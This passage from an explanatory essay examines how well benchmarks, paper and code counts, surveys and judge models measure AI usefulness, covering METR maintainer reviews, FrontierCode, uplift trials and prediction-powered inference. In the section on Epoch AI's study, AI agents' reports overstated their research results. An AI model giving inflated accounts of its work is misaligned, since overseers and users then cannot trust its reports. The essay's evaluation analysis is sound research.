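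METR does not conclude that the models cannot write mergeable code. Each model had one attempt at a problem, while a human contributor can usually revise a patch after comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the faults. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks. However, METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI patches. The newest model in the study came out in 2025.

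METR's *Research Update*, an earlier pilot from August 2025, had a starker result on 18 tasks from two other projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests 38% of the time, but METR's staff read 15 of its patches and found none ready to merge. Part of the difference is that the staff counted missing tests as a fault. The human patches in the pilot were also much larger, averaging over 500 lines compared with about 17 in the later study.

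Only four of the 15 patches had passed the human-written tests. METR estimated that fixing those four would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time a typical task had taken a maintainer. A patch that a maintainer would reject may therefore still be a useful draft.

### Newer models

METR's *Notes*, a list of its shorter studies, includes no repeat with newer models as of mid-November 2026. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the AI coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers turned their standards into grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. A patch scores zero if it fails any criterion the maintainer considers essential. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. Automated tests check some criteria, and a judge model checks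 others, such as readability.

In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. So newer models also fall well short of what maintainers ask for, at least on difficult tasks. But these scores are not comparable with METR's acceptance rates, because no maintainer reviews each patch and Cognition chose the tasks to be hard.

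Maintainers' criteria can also include unstated details. In one FrontierCode task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send all warnings through a new function. The model sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the rest directly. The user would see the same text, but the patch fails. A later change to the function would affect only the first line, which gives the maintainer a reason to reject the patch, though another maintainer might have accepted it.

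### Ranking models and predicting their usefulness

Benchmarks are usually better for ranking models than for measuring how much of the work a model can finish. A company choosing between two models needs only the ranking, but to plan how many programmers it needs, it must know how much the model can finish. The stronger tests from Yu and colleagues lowered scores by 14.6 points on average, but the new ranking of 30 agents had a correlation of 0.82 with the old one. Similarly, eight models averaged 49% on FrontierCode 1.1 and 29% on version 2.0, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between the two.

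Small score differences among the top agents mean little. The top five agents in the study by Yu and colleagues originally scored between 76.4% and 78.8%, and the leader fell to fifth under the stronger tests.

A ranking can also be wrong when models differ in something the tests ignore. METR used its data to estimate each model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

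| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but ties for last by the maintainers' decisions. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the tasks vary little in length, but it is confident that the tests greatly overstate the time horizon.

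Neither column measures how much time a model saves at work. METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower in the first half of 2025, when the best models could already solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified. Newer tools may well speed them up. METR tested this in a second experiment, but a growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR (2026) concluded that their absence probably made the tools look less helpful than they were.

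A maintainer's decision to merge is itself a proxy. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged patches in which coding agents had tried to make software faster. Eighteen delivered the improvement, while nine produced no significant gain or made the software slower. Maintainers also leave AI-written fixes unmerged because of timing and workflow, according to *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), a study of 8,106 pull requests.

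### Validity beyond coding

Few benchmarks get as much scrutiny as SWE-bench, and many that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with no evidence of validity. Later studies have begun to test validity directly.

One test of a benchmark is whether its scores correlate with scores on other benchmarks for the same ability (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on benchmarks for other abilities (discriminant validity). If scores on a reasoning benchmark correlate as strongly with summarising scores as with other reasoning scores, the benchmark probably isn't measuring reasoning in particular. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this test to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. It compares groups of benchmarks because any single one might be invalid. But the benchmarks in a group can also correlate because they share a flaw, just as several judge models can make the same error.

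A more demanding test is criterion validity, or whether scores predict an outcome people care about. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of commonsense tests, points out that cleaning up a dataset does not establish criterion validity. Repairing every broken task in SWE-Bench Pro, for instance, would not make its scores measure readability. The study also examines whether a benchmark adds information beyond a model's general ability.

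*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examined 28 documented cases of AI systems in education, healthcare and software engineering, and found that systems with strong benchmark results often failed to deliver reliable benefits in practice. Documented cases are not a random sample, so they don't show how common such failures are.

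## Output counts and expert judgement in assessing research

Research can't be scored on a fixed set of tasks, as in a benchmark, because nobody can write down in advance what good research will find. Universities and companies therefore count what researchers produce, such as papers or lines of code, or ask experts to judge it. Language models have made both papers and code much easier to produce, so the counts no longer mean what they did a few years ago.

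### Writing as a costly signal

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how a sign of quality can be informative even though anyone is free to display it. His main example was education. Even if a degree taught nothing useful, employers could treat it as a sign of ability as long as less able people found it harder to earn. The condition is

cost to strong candidates < reward for the signal < cost to weak candidates

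In research, clear, precise prose has served as a sign of careful work. Suppose a well-written paper is worth 10 days of work to its author. An author who understands the results thoroughly can write one in 5 days, while an author who doesn't needs 15. Only the first will make the effort, so a reviewer can reasonably infer careful work from good prose. Now suppose a language model cuts these times to 1 day and 2 days. The weaker author still takes longer, but the effort is now worthwhile for both, so the reviewer can no longer tell them apart by their prose.

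### More papers per author

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. To spot AI-assisted papers, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then built a detector from the differences in wording. They dated each author's adoption of AI to the author's first flagged abstract, and compared the change in that author's output with the change for similar authors who had not adopted it.

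Adopters posted 36.2% more papers on arXiv, which covers fields such as mathematics, physics and computer science. The increase was 52.9% on bioRxiv, which covers biology, and 59.8% on SSRN, which covers social science, law and the humanities. Kusumegi and colleagues left out core AI research so that that field's rapid growth would not inflate the results.

These figures don't show that AI caused the increase. Researchers chose when to start using it, and someone with several papers to finish has more reason than usual to try it. The detector also can't register adoption until an author posts a paper, so the "after" period may tend to begin during a productive spell.

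Whatever the cause, a hiring committee that counts papers should be careful. If two biologists do equally good work and one gets 50% more papers out of it with an AI model, the count ranks them by their use of AI. But paper counts already put people who grew up speaking another language at a disadvantage, because writing in English takes them longer. Authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia had increases of 43% to 89%, compared with 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Names are a crude guide to someone's first language, but the pattern suggests that AI may have removed the distortion caused by language while adding one caused by differences in AI use.

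### Complex prose and acceptance

Kusumegi and colleagues also tested whether writing still worked as a signal of quality. They scored each abstract's complexity with the Flesch formula, which uses sentence length and syllables per word. They measured quality by whether preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI assistance, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in all three collections, and also when the researchers measured promotional language instead of complexity.

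Spence's theory explains why the signal would fade, but not why it would reverse. One possible explanation is that complex prose now reflects how much of the writing an author left to the AI model. An author who rewrites the model's draft may produce plainer sentences, and has probably thought harder about the content. Another is that reviewers recognise machine-written prose and mark it down, even when the research is sound.

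The study can't separate these explanations, because publication is itself a proxy that depends on reviewers' opinions. Kusumegi and colleagues checked their result against 28,000 referee reports on the 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, and found the same reversal in the review scores. Using scores avoids some problems with using publication, such as recent preprints having had little time to appear in a journal. But the scores still come from reviewers who could see the prose. They conclude that complex AI-generated language often disguises weak science, which is plausible, but data on acceptance can't establish it.

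They also worry that if prose stops being useful for screening, editors may rely more on an author's reputation and university, which would hurt many of the researchers whom AI has helped.

### Studies that found less change

Research papers as a whole have changed less than these results might suggest. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Most of the trends they measured continued after 2022 much as before. For instance, the use of scientific terms kept rising in every field they studied, and computer science papers kept moving towards a standard set of sections.

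Of 14,484 common words, 796 became markedly more frequent after 2022, among them "underscore" and "establish", while 199 plainer words such as "good" and "happen" declined. Use of "delve", a well-known sign of AI writing, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. Bekkerman and colleagues link the fall to newer models and to public awareness of AI prose. Anyone who had used "delve" to estimate how many papers involved AI would have concluded in 2025 that researchers were giving up AI.

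This study is weak evidence about quality. It measured wording, structure, the range of topics and the growth of research teams, but none of these shows whether a paper's findings are right. A language model trained on scientific papers should be good at reproducing their form, so papers could get worse without any change in the number of sections or technical terms. Most of its results are also averages across whole fields, which can stay steady even if AI-assisted papers differ from the rest.

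Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, compared AI-assisted articles with others in a collection of 69,209 articles on health informatics. The AI-assisted articles cited more sources, on a wider range of topics, and more often had first authors based outside English-speaking countries. They appeared in journals with a higher average impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles. Over equal periods after publication, there was no consistent difference in how often other researchers cited the two groups.

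The two studies looked at different papers, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the findings from preprints. Feng and colleagues' collection contained only published articles, so it excludes any weak AI-assisted work that journals rejected. Kusumegi and colleagues' collection included preprints that never reached a journal. AI could therefore have produced many weak manuscripts without lowering the standard of published articles, if reviewers caught them. Feng and colleagues say their results do not prove better science, and a longer list of sources may only mean that finding sources has become easier.

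### How consistently reviewers decide

In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tested how consistently its reviewers judged papers. They sent 166 submissions to two separate committees without telling the reviewers which papers were in the experiment. The committees disagreed about 43 papers (26%), but they would often have agreed by chance because each rejected most papers. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half.

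The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, after submissions had grown several times over. The committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and about half of the list of accepted papers would again have changed with a different committee. Decisions were still fairly arbitrary, but growth had not made them noticeably more so.

If we assume that each committee's opinions of the papers were normally distributed and that it accepted the papers above a cut-off, both experiments imply a correlation of about 0.55 between committees. This is close to the correlation of 0.52 between two supervisors' ratings of the same employee, even though each committee's decision combines the views of several reviewers.

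Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers. Rejected papers, many of which appeared elsewhere, tended to get more citations if they had better review scores, but there was no such relationship among accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Selection weakens correlations, which may partly explain the result for accepted papers, and citations are also an imperfect measure of quality.

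Kusumegi and colleagues found a reversal in the link between prose and acceptance that inconsistent reviewing can't explain. Random disagreement among reviewers would only have moved the link towards zero. A reversal must have a systematic cause, such as weaker research or reviewers' shared dislike of machine-written prose.

For a single researcher, though, the randomness matters a lot. Suppose a good paper has a 50% chance of acceptance at each conference. A researcher who writes two such papers a year has a one-in-four chance of getting neither accepted, and a committee that judges the researcher on that year alone will learn little.

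### Eight times as much code

AI companies have a similar problem in judging their own research. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. In July, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much more research this represents.

His simplest model divides research into coding and everything else, such as planning experiments and interpreting results:

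research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas function. β is the share of time researchers spent on coding before AI, which Kwa takes to be 50%. If the amount of code rises eightfold and the amount of other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

This formula fixes how easily extra code can make up for a lack of other work. Kwa therefore tried a more general formula that lets this vary through a parameter σ, the elasticity of substitution. Setting σ to 1 gives the formula above. He assumes that researchers divide their time to produce as much research as possible.

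| σ | Implied rise in code per hour of coding | Implied share of time on coding now | Rise in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The last column barely changes. If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers will spend less time coding, so they can only have produced eight times as much code if AI made them enormously faster at it. That frees a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good replacement, they will spend most of their time coding, and a smaller gain in speed is enough to produce the same increase. Anthropic could find out which row is closest to the truth by recording how its researchers spend their time.

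#### When other work is a bottleneck

The extreme case is σ = 0, where code can't replace other work at all. Suppose every project needs 20 hours of coding and 20 hours of other work. A researcher who works 40 hours a week finishes one project a week. If AI made coding instant, the researcher could finish two, because each would still need 20 hours of other work. In general,

largest possible rise in useful code = 1 / share of time that other work took before AI

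If other work took up half of researchers' time, useful code can at most double. It could rise eightfold only if other work took up no more than an eighth of their time.

If half of the work at Anthropic was not coding, researchers may have found ways to speed up or skip that work, for example by running ten experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Or they may be writing at least four times as much code for each project, with the extra code adding little.

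Kwa concludes that code must be able to replace other work to some extent. A sceptic could use the same arithmetic to argue that most of the extra code isn't useful.

#### Whether a line of code is worth what it was

Kwa's estimate of 2.8 also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. He gives several reasons why it might not be:

- AI models may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI.
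- Researchers may write code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other.
- They may spend more time on coding than the research needs, perhaps because it has become more fun.

He also considers a version in which AI speeds up important code much less than unimportant code, which lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. His overall guess is about 2.5.

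Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, whose comments Kwa quotes, thinks the estimate puts too much weight on a single metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Rush thinks the real increase is closer to 2.5 times than 8. On wordiness, Kwa replies that merged code rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times in mid-2026. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, so extra wordiness is unlikely to explain most of the rise. This argument is weaker against Rush's point about low-value code, because people may write more of it as coding takes less effort.

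The share of time spent on coding matters just as much, and Kwa says he is quite unsure of it. The table applies his simplest formula to different assumptions.

| Rise in useful code | If coding took 30% of time | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times (all lines count equally) | 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 4.3 times |
| 4.4 times (Kwa's rough allowance for wordiness) | 1.6 times | 2.1 times | 2.8 times |
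| 2.5 times (Rush's figure) | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 1.9 times |

An eightfold rise in code could therefore mean anything from a modest gain in research to a fourfold one. The true gain could also fall outside the table's range, because the formula leaves out any help AI gives with other work, and some of the new code may be for Anthropic's products rather than research.

Kwa prefers counting code to measuring how fast people write it, because the count reflects what researchers choose to spend their time on. But if managers start to admire high counts, as some did with AI token counts, those choices will be a less reliable guide to what the research needs.

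### Self-reports and trials

Companies can also ask their staff how much AI helps, but METR's trial of early 2025 gives good reason to distrust the answers. The open-source developers in the trial believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when they had taken 19% longer on the randomly chosen tasks where they could use it (with a margin of error from 2% to 39%).

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) said it no longer trusted the results, partly because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

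Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI would save 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. If the developer submits only the first seven to the trial, the measured saving will be 10%, although the average across all ten is 31%.

The results pointed towards a gain in speed. Tasks with AI took 18% less time for developers who had also been in the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, but neither result was statistically significant. Time had also become harder to measure, because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

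*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a later pilot that avoids some of these problems, since participants could not choose an easier task and did not have to work without AI. Everyone had eight hours to make the same AI training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, which METR assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But the pilot shows only how much better one model is than another, on one task where success can be timed.

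#### Speed and value

Some of the gap between self-reports and trials may come from what the question asks about. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and company founders, and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent said AI made them 3 times as fast. METR asked about the value of their work in three ways, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

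An academic could honestly report either a large or a small gain from using AI. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the week's output would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks, so the academic worked 3.9 times as fast. But the academic would never have built the website without AI, and it may add almost nothing to the research.

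Even the lower figures may be too high. METR examined the seven people who gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. It could see the public results of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and people with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply.

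METR (2026) reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report that used a staff survey as evidence that the company's models could not yet automate research. METR found that the survey provided little evidence either way, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the report's conclusion about the risk, but based on other evidence.

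#### The assessment of Anthropic

A company could instead measure how fast its models are improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on 11 weeks of work with internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. It estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain this, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

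This avoids the main weakness of surveys, since a model's test scores do not depend on how productive its makers feel. But the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. As Lorica also notes, much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

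Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, used it to estimate how much faster the researchers must be working. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that progress also comes from greater computing power, so better algorithms must be arriving 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding those algorithms also takes computing power for experiments. If that computing power matters as much as the researchers' work, the work must have sped up 4 to 9 times, the square of the increase for algorithms. She raises her estimate to about 10 times because the easiest discoveries come first, and notes that this fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff of a 12-fold gain.

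That agreement supports the self-reports less than it seems to. Kwa uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which overall progress rises with researchers' work to the power of 0.55, so doubling progress would require researchers to be only 3.5 times as productive. Most of the difference between 3.5 and 10 comes from assumptions that nobody has tested well. Still, Cotra's reasoning and Kwa's both imply that researchers' productivity must rise more than the pace of progress, so a large self-reported gain and a smaller measured one can both be right.

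### Experts judging AI-run research

The most direct check is to have an AI system do research and ask experts how good it is. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) describe ordinary peer review as overstretched and partly random, and propose "shadow evaluations" instead. An AI agent works on the central question of a good paper that has not yet come out, and the paper's authors grade the result.

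Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents couldn't have seen the answers in training, and the graders had already spent months on the same questions. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the research questions, and the authors rejected both results.

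Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would fail. The graders may also favour their own approach to the question, much as SWE-bench's tests sometimes favour one particular patch, but that bias would matter more if the results were close than when an agent hardly answers the question. The accompanying article, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, calls this an unresolved bottleneck and leaves open whether AI progress depends on overcoming it.

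Epoch AI avoided the need for graders by choosing a task with a measurable result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had described in a recent paper, which the models had not seen. The best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

The agents' reports made their results sound better than they were, so anyone judging the research by its write-up would have overrated it. Kusumegi and colleagues saw the same danger in polished papers, but Epoch could compare each report with a measured result.

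These studies tested only a few questions. They are also more consistent with METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic than they might seem, because a company can speed up its research a great deal by having AI do the engineering while people still choose the questions and interpret the results.

#### Rating ideas before anyone tries them

Experts can also misjudge research if they see it too early. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked more than a hundred researchers in language technology to write or review research ideas. Reviewers who didn't know each idea's source rated an AI model's ideas as more novel than those of human experts.

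In a 2025 follow-up, the team randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out either one of the AI model's ideas or a human one. Each spent over 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing the source of the idea. Ratings for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell much further for the AI model's ideas than for the human ideas. The AI model's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored slightly higher on many measures.

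Part of this fall may be a winner's curse, because the team's software had picked the most promising of thousands of AI-generated ideas. The first reviewers also had only a written proposal, which shows whether an idea sounds original but often not whether it works.

Running the experiments reveals more, but 100 hours per idea is too slow for choosing among thousands. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that writes and runs the code for hundreds of AI-generated ideas in parallel, for two problems in training language models. This replaces an expert's guess with an experimental result. It works best for ideas whose value can be measured quickly. An idea that mainly helps people understand why a method works could still score badly.

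## Checking a proxy against a small sample of trusted judgements

An expert's verdict costs far more than a judge model's, but an evaluator doesn't need one for every output. With a few hundred trusted judgements, meaning assessments the evaluator accepts as the standard, the evaluator can estimate the judge model's average error and subtract it.

### Correcting a judge model's pass rate

Suppose a judge model grades 2,000 outputs and passes 70% of them. It also grades another 200, drawn at random from the same source, and so do experts. On these 200, the judge passes 72% and the experts pass 58%, so the judge is 14 points too generous. The corrected pass rate is

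70% − (72% − 58%) = 56%

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method, called prediction-powered inference, in *Science* in 2023. It works even if nobody knows why the judge is too generous, but the 200 outputs must be a random sample. If the experts graded only outputs that looked doubtful, the 14-point gap might not apply to the rest.

The corrected rate is uncertain because both samples are limited. If the judge and the experts disagree on 22% of the 200 outputs, then the judge passed 36 that the experts failed and failed 8 that they passed. The variance has one part for each sample:

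0.70 × 0.30 / 2,000 + (0.22 − 0.14²) / 200 = 0.0001 + 0.0010 = 0.0011

The square root gives a standard error of 3.3 points. The experts' 200 verdicts alone would give an estimate of 58% with a standard error of √(0.58 × 0.42 / 200), or 3.5 points. The judge's 2,000 extra verdicts therefore add very little precision.

The evaluator can do better by giving the judge less weight:

estimate = experts' rate on the 200 + λ × (judge's rate on the 2,000 − judge's rate on the 200)

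Setting λ to 1 gives the 56% above, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on how closely the two sets of verdicts correlate. Here it is 0.55, which gives an estimate of 56.9% with a standard error of 3.0 points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that for pass/fail verdicts, no method of this general kind does better in large samples.

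The table compares judges of different quality. In each case, experts pass 58% of 200 outputs and the judge grades 2,000 more. The last column shows how many expert verdicts would give the same precision without a judge.

| Outputs on which judge and experts disagree | Judge's excess pass rate | Standard error, λ = 1 | Standard error, best λ | Equivalent expert verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 14 points | 4.5 points | 3.5 points | 204 |
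| 22% | 14 points | 3.3 points | 3.0 points | 277 |
| 14% | 14 points | 2.7 points | 2.5 points | 391 |
| 6% | 2 points | 2.0 points | 1.9 points | 664 |

The top three judges are equally generous, but the third is much more useful because all its errors go in the same direction. For example, if marks are out of 100, a judge that always gave exactly 10 points too many would be as good as a perfect one once those 10 points were subtracted.

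*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for how many expert verdicts are needed. When the judge grades far more outputs than the experts do, it reduces that number by a fraction of about R², the square of the correlation between judge and experts. An R² of 0.5 halves the number, and an R² of 0.9 cuts it by 90%. In the opening example, R² is 0.31, so even if the judge graded a million outputs, combining its grades with the 200 expert verdicts would give an estimate only as precise as 288 expert verdicts alone.

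### Reusing a correction for another model

An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from medical testing. It uses the judge's two error rates. In the example, the judge passes 93% of the outputs that experts pass (its sensitivity) and fails 57% of those that experts fail (its specificity). The estimate is

(judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = 0.27 / 0.50 = 54%

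The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the experts'. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error. Here the standard error is nearly 6 points, so the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is always more precise than this method in large samples.

The older method is attractive because an evaluator can measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for many models. This works only if those rates are the same for every model the judge grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on exam questions with two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. With Mistral Large as the judge, J in biology was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Using one correction for two models produced at least one comparison that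 confidently favoured the wrong model.

The simple subtraction has the same problem. Suppose a second model's true pass rate is 59%, but it writes plainly, so the judge overstates its pass rate by only 4 points, giving 63%. Subtracting the first model's 14-point correction gives 49%. The second model then appears 7 points worse than the first, when it is 3 points better. It is safer to collect some expert verdicts for each model.

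### The limit on label savings

Evaluators most want help with the newest models, which may be better than any available judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that R² is at most 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the evaluated model's answers. An unbiased correction based on randomly chosen expert labels can then reduce the number of labels needed by at most half, however many outputs the judge grades.

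For example, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge's verdicts are also right 900 times. A judge that passed every answer would be this accurate, but its verdicts wouldn't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The most useful judge with this accuracy fails all 100 wrong answers but also 100 correct ones, so half the answers it fails are correct. The R² between its verdicts and the answers' correctness is 0.44.

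Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge's high rate of agreement with experts does little to ensure accurate evaluations if its scores are used without correction. A judge that agrees with the truth 90% of the time can overrate one model by 10 points and underrate another by 10, so two models must differ by more than 20 points for the evaluator to be sure of ranking them correctly. The ranking can even be completely reversed if the judge grades by comparing answers with its own and every model under test gets right everything the judge gets right, because each further question a model gets right then counts against it.

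In the experiments, using a judge model reduced the number of trusted judgements needed by less than half, except when the judge was much stronger than the model it graded. Those models are now old, but the proof does not depend on which models are used. It applies equally to crowdworkers who know less than the experts.

The twofold limit doesn't hold when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many errors as the evaluated model, the expert labels could be worth up to four times as many. The gain can be much smaller, though. In the opening example, the judge makes about half as many errors as the model it grades, but using it makes 200 expert labels worth only as much as 277.

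### Very small samples

Many teams have only a few dozen expert verdicts. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) uses simulations to test when correction still works with so few. Arawjo recommends at least 30 expert labels for each system under comparison, and his software does not report corrected results with fewer than 15. He considers a judge worth using if R² is at least 0.4, at which point the expert labels are as informative as about 1.5 times as many labels without the judge. He advises ignoring the judge if R² is below 0.2.

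He also found that uncorrected judge scores can mislead even when the judge agrees strongly with experts. In simulations where two systems were equally good, tests on raw scores often found a significant difference. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk of this false positive was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". This happens because when a judge has little random error, even a small systematic error can produce a statistically significant difference.

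In a constructed example, a student tells an AI feedback tool to write more plainly, which improves its feedback by 1.5 points out of 25. The judge that scores the feedback agrees with the student's own ratings at 0.83, which looks reassuring. But it gives longer answers higher scores, so it measures a difference of −0.08 points. After the student grades 15 outputs from each version and uses those grades to correct the judge's estimate, the difference is 1.43 points, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

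An evaluator needs separate labels for tuning the judge and for measuring its errors. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) simulated fitting a predictor to 200 labels and then checking it against the same labels. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 87% of the time. Fitting and checking on separate parts of the data raised this to 94% but made the intervals about a third wider. Arawjo warns that even rewording the judge's instructions after looking at its mistakes causes the same problem as fitting and checking on the same labels.

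### When the experts disagree

The correction moves the judge's pass rate to the rate experts would give, which is not always the true rate. If the experts are 5 points too generous, the corrected rate will be too, and the standard error won't reflect this. Random mistakes can also bias the rate. If 60% of outputs are good and experts misjudge a random 10% of both good and bad ones, they will pass 58% of all outputs (54% that are good and 4% that are bad).

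Several 2026 studies used Cohen's kappa to measure disagreement between people. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, kappa on one classification was 0.52 between a judge model and an expert, and 0.54 between two experts. A better judge model could not have raised the first figure much, because the categories were hard to apply.

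Cheaper human judges may not agree with experts. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) compared the majority verdict of paid online annotators with its authors' own careful labels. Agreement (kappa) was 0.62 on whether an AI agent's response leaked private information, but 0.39 on whether it left out something it should have included. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that different pools of annotators disagree a lot about individual items, and that a leaderboard with few models can hide this.

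Some disagreement among experts comes from vague instructions. *Thomson* (2026) recommends that experts first label a practice batch full of difficult cases, and that a neutral expert settle any deadlock. This batch helps improve the instructions, but the evaluator shouldn't use it to estimate the correction, because it is not a random sample.

Experts may also disagree because they value different things. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that evaluators should study this kind of disagreement, and cites earlier work showing that majority votes can erase it. If litigators pass 50% of an AI model's legal memos and contract lawyers pass 66%, an average of 58% describes neither group's view. Reporting a corrected rate for each group would be more informative.

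### Prentice's criterion and the surrogate paradox

Evaluators often want to know whether a change, such as a new drug or a new prompt, improves results, not just how good a set of outputs is. Medical researchers call a proxy used for this purpose a surrogate. For instance, they might measure blood pressure after a few months instead of waiting years to count heart attacks.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate. Once we know the proxy, knowing whether someone received the treatment should tell us nothing more about the outcome:

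P(outcome | proxy, treatment) = P(outcome | proxy)

Suppose a new prompt raises the checklist scores of AI-written reports. The criterion requires that, among reports scoring 80, those from the new prompt are right as often as those from the old one. If the new prompt raises scores by adding sources that don't support the claims, its reports scoring 80 will be right less often than the old ones, and the criterion won't be met.

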